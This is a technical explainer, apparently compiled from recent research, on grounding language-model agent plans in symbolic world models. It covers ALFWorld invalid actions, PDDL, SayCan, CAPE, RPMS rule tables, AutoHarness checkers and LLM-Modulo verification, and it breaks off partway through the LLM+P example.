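# Grounding language-model plans in a symbolic world model for embodied and game-playing agents

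## Invalid actions and what a symbolic world model contains

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to choose actions in an environment such as a kitchen with a real robot in it, a simulated household, a text adventure or a board game. Each environment has rules about what can happen when, and most of what a language model encodes about those rules comes from written text. A symbolic world model is an explicit, inspectable description of an environment's state, the actions possible in it and what each action changes. Grounding means tying the language model's proposed actions to the environment's actual state and rules, and a symbolic world model is one way to do it. Researchers in automated planning have written symbolic world models since the early 1970s, but pairing them with language models is recent.

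Suppose a household agent has to put a hot potato on the table. It is standing in front of the fridge, the potato is inside, and the language model proposes "take potato 1 from fridge 1". The command names the right object and place, but the fridge is closed, so the reply is "Nothing happens." This example is set in ALFWorld, a simulator that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built for training and testing agents. *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) reports nearly the same failure from a real agent, which tried "take potato 1 from countertop 3" three times and got the same reply. The rules used below come from that paper's hand-written manual for ALFWorld.

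### Kinds of invalid action

An invalid action is one the environment rejects, commonly for one of three reasons. The command may be badly formed, so the environment cannot parse it. It may refer to an object that is not there. Or it may be well formed and refer to a real object but have an unmet precondition, something that must be true before the action can happen, such as the door being open in the potato case.

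Bad formatting now accounts for only a small part of the problem. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that in ALFWorld, 0.5% of the agent's turns had an invalid format, while 11.8% were well formed but not among the "admissible" actions, ALFWorld's term for those that would work at that moment. The agent chose these inadmissible actions even though its prompt listed every admissible one at every turn.

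ALFWorld gives the same reply to all of these failures, so you cannot tell from its logs which kind occurred. Other test suites separate them. For each step of a plan, the validator in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) checks first whether the action and its objects exist in the formal description, then whether the objects are of the right type, and then whether the preconditions hold. A type mismatch counts as an affordance error, where an affordance is what an agent can do with an object or in a situation at a given moment. The validator divides unmet preconditions into steps in the wrong order, missing steps and superfluous steps.

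In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models on household tasks and found a 45.2% rate of errors that stop a plan from executing, including missing steps (19.5%) and unnecessary steps (14.2%). Typical omissions were standing up before walking, or opening a closed container before taking something out of it. They attribute these omissions to reporting bias, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. For example, an instruction to put the turkey on the table leaves out the plate. The models are two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the explanation does not depend on the models' age.

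An action can also be allowed but useless. In one log from *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026), an agent looking for a pencil arrives at desk 2, where the pencil is in plain view, and then examines the desk several times, getting the same description each time. The environment's rules allow this. ALFWorld doesn't always distinguish invalid actions from useless ones, because it also returns "Nothing happens" for some commands that merely change nothing. *RewardFlow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is already at cabinet 1 and issues "go to cabinet 1" again.

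The share of failures caused by invalid actions varies between agents. *SkillDAG* (2026) attributed 32 of 46 failed ALFWorld episodes to loops of "Nothing happens", most often because the agent was trying to handle an object that was somewhere else. *SkillFM* (2026), with a different agent, also had 46 failures. The agent never picked up the right type of object in 39 of them, and only 21 contained any inadmissible actions.

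### State drift

An uninformative reply such as "Nothing happens" does lasting damage because the agent acts on a running record of the world, kept in its prompt history or in a separate memory. State drift is the divergence of this record from the world's actual state. Yuan and colleagues describe a cycle in which a wrong record leads the agent to try actions with unmet preconditions, the environment replies "Nothing happens" more often, and the language model misreads these replies and makes the record worse.

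In one of their own logs, the task calls for a hot apple, and the agent begins with "open fridge 1" from the middle of the room. Nothing happens because the agent has not walked to the fridge. In its reasoning text, the language model infers that the fridge must already be open. The agent then tries to take an apple from it, nothing happens again, and the model infers that the fridge contains no apple. Neither inference is supported, and a later visit shows that the fridge is closed. The prompt included a rule that "Nothing happens" means an unmet precondition, but the language model picked the wrong precondition. The mistake wasted two steps because there was an apple on the countertop. If the only apple had been in the fridge, the agent would have ruled out the correct location.

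Pickups also fail when the agent's hand is full, since an ALFWorld agent can carry only one object at a time. In an example from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent told to clean a cloth picks up a hand towel almost at once. When it later reaches a countertop with the cloth on it, "take cloth 3" fails, as does every other pickup it tries. *State-OPD* (2026) compared two training methods on a task with two CDs, where the second pickup fails for the same reason. The agent trained with one method changed course and finished in six turns, while the other repeated the pickup until it ran out of turns. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, found such loops in agents already trained in ALFWorld with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

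Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, measured how little agents use the environment's reply to an action. They made each pickup, placement or similar manipulation fail with probability 0.3. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on ALFWorld retried the failed action in 13 of 403 cases. It usually detected the failure only when a later action proved impossible, which added 7.4 steps per episode. Such random failures never occur in ALFWorld training, so lack of practice may explain part of the result.

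### States, actions and transitions

A symbolic world model keeps its own record, and updates it by rule. The state s is a set of facts that are true right now, such as at(fridge) or closed(fridge). Any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action a comes with three further sets: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The last two together are its effects. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, write the two rules in the standard form. An action is applicable in state s when

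pre(a) ⊆ s

that is, when every precondition is among the current facts. The next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

or, in words, the old facts minus those the action deletes, plus those it adds. The step from s to s′ is a transition.

In the potato example, the failed command has the preconditions at(fridge), open(fridge), in(potato, fridge) and hand-empty. The state contains closed(fridge) but not open(fridge), so pre(a) is not a subset of s and the action is not applicable. A program can establish this by looking up four facts before the agent moves. It can also report which fact was missing, which the message "Nothing happens" does not. Absent facts count as false and the subset test only checks whether facts are present, so an empty hand needs its own fact here, hand-empty.

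The whole task takes seven actions. The potato starts in the closed fridge and the agent in the middle of the room.

| Action | Facts before | Facts after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to fridge | at(middle), hand-empty, closed(fridge), in(potato, fridge) | at(fridge), hand-empty, closed(fridge), in(potato, fridge) |
| 2. Open fridge | at(fridge), hand-empty, closed(fridge), in(potato, fridge) | at(fridge), hand-empty, open(fridge), in(potato, fridge) |
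| 3. Take potato from fridge | at(fridge), hand-empty, open(fridge), in(potato, fridge) | at(fridge), open(fridge), holding(potato) |
| 4. Go to microwave | at(fridge), open(fridge), holding(potato) | at(microwave), open(fridge), holding(potato) |
| 5. Heat potato with microwave | at(microwave), open(fridge), holding(potato) | at(microwave), open(fridge), holding(potato), hot(potato) |
| 6. Go to table | at(microwave), open(fridge), holding(potato), hot(potato) | at(table), open(fridge), holding(potato), hot(potato) |
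| 7. Put potato on table | at(table), open(fridge), holding(potato), hot(potato) | at(table), open(fridge), hand-empty, on(potato, table), hot(potato) |

The goal is also a set of facts, hot(potato) and on(potato, table). Both are in the last state, so the plan succeeds. A plan can be executable without reaching the goal. If the agent skipped the microwave, every action would still be applicable, but the plan would end with a cold potato on the table.

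Row 5 is unusual because ALFWorld's heating rule differs from how a real microwave works. In ALFWorld, heating is a single action whose only preconditions are that the agent is at the microwave and is holding the object. The door can stay shut, and the object never leaves the agent's hand. An agent that first puts a potato in the microwave, as a person would, loses holding(potato), and the heat command then fails. Yuan and colleagues call this a frequent source of errors and mark the rule as critical in their manual. The simplification comes from the text version of the game. In the 3D version, one heat command stands for several physical movements, which a separate controller carries out. A symbolic world model therefore has to follow the rules of the agent's environment, even where they differ from those of a real kitchen.

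### PDDL, tree search and partial observability

The standard notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, its designers wanted it mainly for the planning competitions of 1998 and 2000, where many programs had to read the same problems. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain holds the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the problem holds the objects, the starting state and the goal. The third action in the table, written for any object ?o and any container ?c with a door, looks like this:

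```
(:action take
  :parameters (?o ?c)
  :precondition (and (at ?c) (open ?c) (in ?o ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?o)
               (not (in ?o ?c))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

A classical planner is a program that reads such a description and finds a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal. ALFWorld's text engine runs on PDDL and uses a classical planner to keep track of the game, so the simulator already contains, in symbolic form, the rules an agent breaks when it attempts an invalid action.

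Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), another way to plan, grows a tree of possible continuations from the current state. Each round follows branches that have scored well or have rarely been tried, adds a new continuation at the end, estimates how good the resulting state is, and passes that estimate back up the tree to guide later rounds. MCTS has to compute what an action would do without performing it, and it uses the transition formula for this.

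Both methods require the current state, but an agent seldom knows all of it, a problem called partial observability. The table above lists in(potato, fridge) from the start, whereas a real agent would have to look for the potato first. Jansen (2021), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, gives the example of a locked container, whose contents stay unknown until someone unlocks it. The agent can maintain a belief state, a running estimate of the facts it cannot currently observe. The check pre(a) ⊆ s then runs on this estimate, so it can give the wrong answer when the estimate is wrong.

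### The test environments

ALFWorld is the most common benchmark. It has six types of task, such as heating an object and placing it or finding two objects and placing both, with 3,553 training games, 140 test games in familiar rooms and 134 in unseen ones. Success rates on the games in unseen rooms should be interpreted cautiously, because Chen and Chen solved all 134 with a fixed script. The script searches containers and surfaces in an order based on where objects tended to be in the training games until it finds the target, then runs a set routine for the task type. It averaged 9.7 steps. The benchmark's own hand-coded expert solved 90.3% of the games. A second version of the script, which read only the list of admissible actions and not the room descriptions, also solved every game.

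Whether an agent receives the list of valid actions matters when comparing results. Many researchers provide it at every turn. The simulator computes the list from its own rules, so such an agent already receives the output of a perfect symbolic world model. Others, including Albinhassan and colleagues, withhold it. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agent with such a list, but dropped it because the agent did not learn preconditions and scored zero when they moved it to the 3D version.

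VirtualHome represents household activities as programs that act on the objects in furnished 3D apartments. Most of the tasks that Albinhassan and colleagues drew from it involve moving several objects into a dishwasher, microwave or fridge. A successful plan takes at most eight high-level actions, compared with as many as 30 in ALFWorld.

ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, such as boiling water, with 24 commands, up to 100 steps and a score from 0 to 100. The agent must "focus on" the substance under study. Focusing on the wrong object is allowed but ends the episode with a score of −100.

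Text adventures are older commercial and hobby games, played entirely by typing. In *Zork*, for example, the player climbs trees, moves leaves and finds a grating. The reply to "open grating" is that it is locked, which is far more helpful than ALFWorld's reply. The difficulty is the number of possible commands. Jansen cites an estimate that common games of this kind have 150 to 300 action templates, each with slots for objects.

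Minecraft-like worlds consist of large 3D blocks that the agent can collect, destroy and combine. They offer few basic actions, but a crafting recipe is little more than a precondition and an effect, and recipes build on one another in long chains. In board games such as chess, the whole state is visible and the rules are exact and public, so it is always clear whether a move is legal.

### Where to keep the rules

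Researchers disagree about where an agent should keep its knowledge of such rules, and they have proposed five main approaches. An action checker keeps the rules alongside the language model, often in an affordance table that lists the conditions under which each type of action works, and accepts or rejects each proposed action before execution. Formal planning keeps them in PDDL or a similar notation and uses a classical planner or a tree search to choose the sequence of actions. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "potato, in, fridge", which the agent updates as it explores and consults when it chooses an action. A code world model expresses the rules as a runnable program, which a language model usually writes and corrects itself. This approach suits environments such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The fifth approach, a direct policy, leaves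 the rules inside the language model, which picks each action itself with no external model or search.

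## The case for checking each action

A language model trained on millions of recipes and household guides already encodes that a hot potato needs a source of heat and that a spill calls for a sponge. It lacks knowledge of the present situation, such as whether the fridge door is open. Researchers who favour checking each action conclude that the language model should keep the planning and that the rest of the system only has to supply a reliable signal of what is possible now. That takes about half of a symbolic world model. The system tests whether pre(a) ⊆ s for the next action, and nobody has to write add(a) and del(a) as long as the agent can read the new state from the environment after it acts.

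### Valid-action lists

Text-game simulators have long supplied the most complete form of this signal, a list of every command that would work at the current step. A cooking game, for example, lists "dice the carrot" only while the agent holds both a carrot and a knife. Jansen and Côté (2022), in *TEXTWORLDEXPRESS*, reported that nearly all agents of the time needed such a list, and called it a "valid-action handicap". Agents needed it because in most games they can form hundreds of thousands of combinations of actions and objects at a single step. With the list, an agent chooses among commands that will work instead of composing one that the game may reject.

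The list of valid actions is slow to build for older games. Jericho, an interface to commercial games such as *Zork*, tries every combination at each step and records which ones work, and it ran at about one step per second in Jansen and Côté's measurements. Their own simulator generates the list alongside the game and ran at 32,000 steps per second in Python. Both methods need a simulator, and a physical robot can't try every possible grasp in a kitchen and then undo each one. Even with the lists, the best agents scored only about 12% on games like *Zork*.

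Benchmark designers still have to decide whether to give the model a list of legal actions. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, can include this list in the prompt but does not by default. An illegal action uses up a step, and the model gets back an unchanged board with no error message.

### SayCan: multiplying usefulness by feasibility

A robot with no simulator to query needs an estimate of which actions are possible. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built one for SayCan, a system that controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. SayCan's language models are now several generations old, but much of the later work builds on its design.

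The robot had 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Each came with a text label, a control policy and a value function, which is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The training reward was 1 if the skill ended in success and 0 if it did not, so the value function's output, given the current camera image, is an estimate of the probability that the skill would succeed from here. At each step SayCan picks the skill π with the highest value of

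p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

where i is the user's instruction, ℓ_π the skill's label, s the current state and c_π the event that the skill completes successfully. The first factor comes from the language model. It does not write a plan freely. Instead it scores every label as a possible next line of the plan, so it can never propose a skill the robot doesn't have. The second factor is the value function's estimate. Multiplying them makes sense on the assumption that a failed skill contributes nothing, while a successful one helps with the probability the language model gave it.

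Suppose the instruction is to clean up a spill and no sponge is in view. These numbers are invented:

| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up sponge" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| "find sponge" | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The language model alone would have had the robot try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the model's score for each skill by that skill's value makes the robot look for a sponge first. SayCan then adds "find sponge" to the prompt and scores every skill again. With a sponge now in front of the camera, the value of "pick up sponge" rises. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

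This check is soft, so a high enough score from the language model can outweigh it. If the language model had given "pick up sponge" 0.95 and "find sponge" only 0.02, the products would have been 0.095 and 0.018, and the robot would have tried to grasp a sponge that wasn't there. An exact rule would have blocked the grasp regardless of the language model's score.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with three human raters judging each attempt. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, it chose correctly for 81% and carried out 60%. When they removed the value functions and always took the skill the language model scored highest, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. When they instead let the language model write each step freely and matched it to the nearest skill, still without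 value functions, 74% of plans were correct.

The value functions made the most difference on instructions that depend on the current state. Eleven of the 101 instructions tested this directly, for example by asking for a can on the counter when the robot had already done part of the job. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), against two (18%) without value functions, though the sample is small. On 15 plainly worded instructions such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", both versions planned 93% correctly. This fits the view, because the value functions helped most where the language model could not have known the answer. However, about 12 of the 17 extra correct plans came from other kinds of instruction, and on simple one-step requests the share of correct plans rose from 73% to 100%.

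The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors and the value functions caused 35%. On long tasks, the language model often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. When Ahn and colleagues swapped in a weaker language model, FLAN, correct plans dropped from 84% to 70%. They concluded that as long as the language model does the planning, a better one improves the robot without any change to its skills. They also acknowledged that when a skill fails despite a high value estimate, nothing in the loop reports the failure.

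### From whole skills to single tokens

SayCan scores every skill at every step, so its cost grows with the number of skills. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, moved the same product down to single tokens, the word fragments that a language model outputs one at a time. Each new token w_n is the one that maximises

p_LLM(w_n | w_1…w_(n−1), i) × p_G(w_1…w_n | s)

The first factor is the language model's usual probability for the next token. The second, the grounding function, estimates how well the command so far fits the current state, so it has to score unfinished commands. After "pick up", it should give a high score if the robot can pick up anything. Once the name of an object follows, the score should drop sharply unless that object is within reach.

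On the same tasks, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time and Grounded Decoding 50%, but SayCan used about 114 times as many tokens. Grounded Decoding does worse partly because it commits to one token at a time. Beam search, which keeps several partial commands until the end, raised its success rate to 60% while using 4.3 times as many tokens as the basic version. In a simulated maze with tasks of more than 100 steps, an ungrounded language model succeeded in 54% of episodes, Grounded Decoding in 78%, and Grounded Decoding with beam search in 88%. On easy mazes, the ungrounded model already succeeded in 96% of episodes.

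A grounding function can also be a hand-written rule. To keep a robot away from hazards, Huang and colleagues gave a near-zero score to any command containing "knife" or "red" (red boxes stood for danger). With such rules, the method starts to resemble a strict action checker, and researchers in formal planning have since used PDDL rules in the same role.

Huang and colleagues doubted that describing the situation in the prompt would be enough, because many constraints on a robot are awkward to put in words. For example, an object may be visible but out of reach, or a block may be stuck under another one.

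### Naming the unmet precondition

Scoring or filtering actions steers a language model away from bad ones without telling it why they are bad. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a reason. The language model writes the next step in plain English, and a second model matches it to the closest action available to the agent. The system then checks that action's preconditions against the environment. If one fails, the system adds a line such as "Error: I am not holding cereal" to the prompt and asks for a correct step. The language model answers "Grab cereal", and the plan continues from there.

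The experiments covered 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome scenes and varied how much detail the error line included. Human annotators judged whether each plan would achieve its task.

| Method | Fully executable plans | Plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| Try the next-best actions until one works | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| "Task failed" only | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| Unmet precondition named | 98.3% | 42.6% |
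| Precondition named, plus three worked examples of errors and corrections | 98.6% | 47.0% |

Almost all of the improvement in executability came from telling the language model that the step had failed and asking it for a repair. Naming the precondition added little on its own. It seemed to matter more on a four-legged Spot robot with one arm, where the share of correct plans rose from 18% with "task failed" to 32% with the precondition named and 45% with worked examples added. But that test had only 12 runs, and the annotators often disagreed.

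CAPE needs someone to write the preconditions of every skill in advance, and it assumes that each skill works perfectly once its preconditions hold. SayCan avoids the first requirement by using learned estimates, but the language model cannot work out what to fix from a number like 0.1.

### Affordance tables

RPMS, the system that Yuan and colleagues built for ALFWorld, puts the conditions in a table. The core of it fits in a few lines:

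| Action | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Take object from place | Agent is at the place, hand is empty, and the container is open if it has a door |
| Put object in or on place | Agent is at the place and holds the object |
| Open container | Agent is at the container and it is closed |
| Heat object | Agent is at the microwave and holds the object |
| Cool object | Agent is at the fridge and holds the object |

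To use the table, the system has to track where the agent is and what it holds. RPMS keeps a belief state with four entries: the agent's location, the object in its hand, which containers are open, and where each object was last seen. A short program updates it by matching patterns in the game's replies, without calling the language model. After a successful "go to fridge 1", for instance, the location becomes fridge 1. The belief state leaves out whether an object is hot, because no later action depends on it.

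RPMS, however, pastes the rules into the prompt at every step and lets the language model choose, without blocking any action. Huang and colleagues doubted this approach. In the hot-apple log described earlier, the agent tried to open the fridge from the middle of the room, even though the prompt contained the full set of rules, including one to check preconditions before every action. The belief state included the agent's location, but the state summary at the top of that prompt listed only its empty hand. A checker that compared the command with the table would have blocked it before the agent wasted a step.

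The second component is a memory of 233 entries from practice on other tasks, mostly lessons from failed actions. RPMS retrieves an entry only if it matches the current state of the agent's hand, and it drops any entry that contradicts a rule. Yuan and colleagues ran a 2×2 test on the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, switching the rules and the memory on and off separately. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and allowed one attempt per task.

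| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| **Rules** | 50.7% | 59.7% |

The rules alone added 14.9 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The memory's contribution is less certain. A weaker variant of the full system solved 53.0% of the tasks, but its difference from rules alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.783), and no such test was run on the final version. Memory without rules cut success from 55.6% to 11.1% on one task type, examining an object under a lamp.

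Some of the 14.9-point gain may come from the rule manual's advice on how to search, rather than from the table of conditions. The manual includes where food is usually kept, for example, and advice to look on open surfaces before opening cupboards. The largest gain from rules alone was on plain pick-and-place tasks, from 33.3% to 75.0%. Those tasks involve no heating or cooling, so better searching may explain a good part of that improvement.

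The full system helped stronger models too, by smaller margins:

| Model | Baseline | RPMS | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 59.7% | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.4% | 88.1% | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 98.5% | 11.9 |

Yuan and colleagues ran the 2×2 test in ALFWorld only with the smallest model, so we don't know how much of the other two gains came from the rules. The pattern was similar in ScienceWorld with GPT-4, where the average score rose from 44.9 to 51.3 with rules alone, 46.0 with memory alone and 54.0 with both.

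### Checkers that a language model writes

Every new environment needs a new hand-written table. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the checker instead. They started from a chess competition on Kaggle in which 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, came from illegal moves.

The same model writes two Python functions for each game. One proposes a legal move from the text of the board, and the other takes a board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. The process then runs in a loop:

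1. The code plays in ten parallel copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. The system collects up to five failed steps with their error messages.
3. The language model receives the old code and the errors, and writes a new version.
4. The system keeps all versions in a tree and chooses which one to refine next, balancing versions with a high share of legal moves against versions it has seldom tried.

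If the checking function approves a move that the game rejects, the model revises both that function and the one that proposes moves. If the checking function correctly rejects the move, the model revises only the function that proposes moves. The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess needed 64. Lou and colleagues first removed any printed list of available moves so the code could not copy it.

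The finished code can serve as a filter, a verifier or a policy. A filter generates a set of legal moves for the language model to rank. A verifier checks the move the language model proposes and, if it is illegal, prompts the model again with a warning. A policy chooses the move itself, without using the language model during the game. Lou and colleagues concentrated on the verifier.

In test runs on 145 text games, all of the verifier's moves were legal. In actual play of 16 one-player games, between 96.6% and 100% of the language model's moves were legal with the verifier. The illegal moves probably occurred because the model produces stranger moves than those in the verifier's training. The model's average reward in these games was 0.745 with the verifier and 0.673 without it, compared with 0.707 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 two-player games, the model with the verifier won 56.3%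 of its matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

Two puzzles, Peg Jump and Rush Hour, account for two-thirds of the total gain in the one-player games. Without the checker, the model made illegal moves on 32% of its turns in Peg Jump and 18% in Rush Hour. In six of the 16 games, it already had a perfect score, so the checker could not raise it. Some of the other changes look like noise. In Bandit, for example, the model almost never moved illegally with or without the checker, yet its reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 with the checker.

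The comparison also favors the checker, which had many rounds of feedback from each game while the plain model had none. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that the baseline should get a similar budget for feedback and computation. Under matched budgets, they still found a large benefit in long games, where automatically improved harnesses (the code around a language model) beat a search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3.

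Lou and colleagues stopped at a checker because they consider it "unnecessarily onerous" to have a language model write a full code world model for complex games in which a comparatively simple strategy is enough. In chess, the checker has to decide whether a move is legal, while a world model must also produce the next position correctly every time. In a card game, a world model must handle hidden hands as well. They add that a full model makes no use of the language model's own strategic ability, whereas a checker lets it choose among legal moves. *DemoEvolve* (2026) describes an automatic search that arrived at a similar division of labour. In harder games or with stronger models, code handled the rules, probabilities and legal actions, and the language model made the strategic judgements. With weaker models, the search moved more of the decision into code.

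A checker can also reject legal moves, and the AutoHarness loop has no step to catch this. Its training score counts how many attempted moves were legal, so a checker that approved only one safe kind of move could still score 100%. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured both kinds of error for agents that type commands into a computer's shell. A checker that tested the syntax, program name and options caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. All of those false alarms came from the options test, which relied on each program's sometimes incomplete or hard-to-parse help text. The syntax and program-name tests rejected no valid commands and caught half of the invalid ones, so Althoubi recommends blocking on those two and only warning about options. The whole check takes under three milliseconds.

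### What a one-step check misses

Raman and colleagues tested SayCan with an error-free checker by giving it perfect affordances, read directly from the VirtualHome simulator. Every plan was executable, but annotators judged only 28.9% of them correct, compared with 38.2% for the system with no feedback. The researchers had to cut SayCan's choices from more than 50,000 possible actions to at most 1,500 at each step, which may have hurt it, and SayCan beat the system without feedback on the Spot robot. Still, their explanation for the lower score is plausible. The filter removes impossible actions, but the remaining action that would fix the problem may have too low a probability to be chosen.

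Their own example of preparing for a run shows how this can happen. The agent is sitting down, so "walk to shoes" fails. It needs to "stand up" first, but a language model gives such an obvious step a low probability because of reporting bias. An allowed but pointless action, such as "look at shoes", could easily score higher without changing the state before the next choice. With CAPE, the prompt would contain "I am sitting down", which makes "stand up" the natural reply.

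Agents in the other systems also make legal moves that lead nowhere. In the Fifteen Puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, AutoHarness raised the share of legal moves from 84.7% to 96.6%, but the reward rose only from 0.107 to 0.162. Code that chose the moves itself reached a reward of 0.597. In RPMS, the baseline agent failed 86 times, each time by running out of steps. With the rules switched on, it failed 66 times, and 39 of those episodes ended early after a wrong action. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as the agent becoming more decisive, and sometimes deciding wrongly.

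Checking each action cannot catch omissions, which are changes the task requires but the agent never attempts. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, found that omissions were the most frequent error for every agent they studied on errands in simulated phone apps. The checker also passes some wrong actions, because it tests only whether their preconditions hold. For example, an agent told to split a dinner bill may confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message.

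The proposed remedy is to have the language model list specific ways an action could be wrong, commit to that list, and then look for evidence of each before acting. When the list was written in advance, asking how an action could be wrong led to 81.6% of tasks completed, against 76.0% for asking what the action requires. The method also reduced omissions to 16.1 per 100 tasks, from 24.9 with an earlier checker that asked what actions require. It could catch omissions because declaring the task finished is itself an action, and so is checked. It rejected that declaration in 20.7% of the tasks that ended in failure, while the earlier checker did so in 1.8%. But this check relies on the language model to compare the action with the user's goal, which a table of preconditions cannot do because it contains no goal.

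Defenders of checking can reply that the language model, not the checker, is supposed to plan. Most of SayCan's errors came from its language model, and a better language model removed many of them. This defense works when the language model can predict the consequences of its moves far enough ahead unaided. When it can't, the system has to compute those consequences, so it needs to represent actions' effects as well as their preconditions. Lou and colleagues accept this for two-player games, where a good policy often has to search through the opponent's possible replies. They note that their method would then have to learn a code world model.

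## The case for formal rules and search

A system that represents the effects of actions as well as their preconditions can compute the state after each action in a plan and compare the final state with the goal before the agent moves. Classical planners do this, and many researchers in automated planning think language models should work with such planners instead of replacing them. On this view, the language model translates between English and formal notation and suggests plans or rules, while a formal system guarantees that the plan reaches the goal. That guarantee depends on the rules being correct. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a recent paper that takes this view, states this condition explicitly.

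Some people who hold this view want the language model to propose whole plans for a verifier to check, while others want a classical planner to find the plan.

### Kambhampati's argument for external verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, belongs to the first group. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist, what they require and what they change. The second is assembling them into a sequence in which no step spoils a later one. Language models are good at the first job because people have written a lot about how things are done. A fluent list of steps can hide that nobody has done the second job, just as a wedding plan can look complete because nobody tries to execute it literally.

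Their main evidence came from classical planning problems such as Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. They also tested models on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the objects and actions in the same problems. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which only matches symbols, but Claude 3 Opus's success rate fell from 59.3% to 0%. They concluded that the models were retrieving plans that resembled ones in their training data. GPT-4 also did worse on graph-colouring puzzles when it criticised its own solutions, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

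One theoretical argument is that a language model takes the same time to produce the next token however hard the question is, so it can't be reasoning in a principled way about problems that need more time. This argument is weaker for newer reasoning models, which can spend more computation on harder problems by writing long derivations before they answer.

Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

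1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. It converts the plan into whatever notation each critic needs.
3. The critics examine the plan. Hard critics test correctness. One example is VAL, a program that runs a plan against PDDL rules. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can themselves be language models.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt. The feedback can be as short as "try again" or can list every error and suggest repairs.
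5. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the budget runs out.

The loop is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is correct according to the critics' rules. It isn't complete, because it returns nothing if the language model never generates a correct plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate was 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It was only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld because the model seldom produced a plausible candidate, but VAL still accepted no incorrect plans.

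Reasoning models then beat the 2024 scores. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but it cost $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. In response, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) calls such models "better generators". They still failed on larger problems, and when a problem had no solution they often produced an impossible plan with an elaborate justification, which a verifier would have rejected. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) adds that an ordinary language model in a loop with a verifier can sometimes match o1 for much less money.

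Frontier models have since improved further at solving planning problems unaided, so the claim that language models can't plan is no longer enough to justify formal rules and search. The argument about guarantees still holds, because even if a model is right 98% of the time, a verifier is needed to tell whether a given plan is one of the other 2%.

### LLM+P: translate, solve, translate back

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a classical planner to find the plan. One example starts with a tower of five blocks, ordered b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom. The goal is to have b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. When asked for a plan directly, GPT-4 put b3 on b5 in its second step and b2 on b5 in its fourth, although a block can hold only one other block. LLM+P handles the problem in three steps.

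**Text to PDDL.** The language model turns the English description into a problem file. A correct one looks like this:

```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (arm-empty) (on-table b1) (on b2 b1)
       (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5))
(:goal (and (on b4 b1) (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5)))
```

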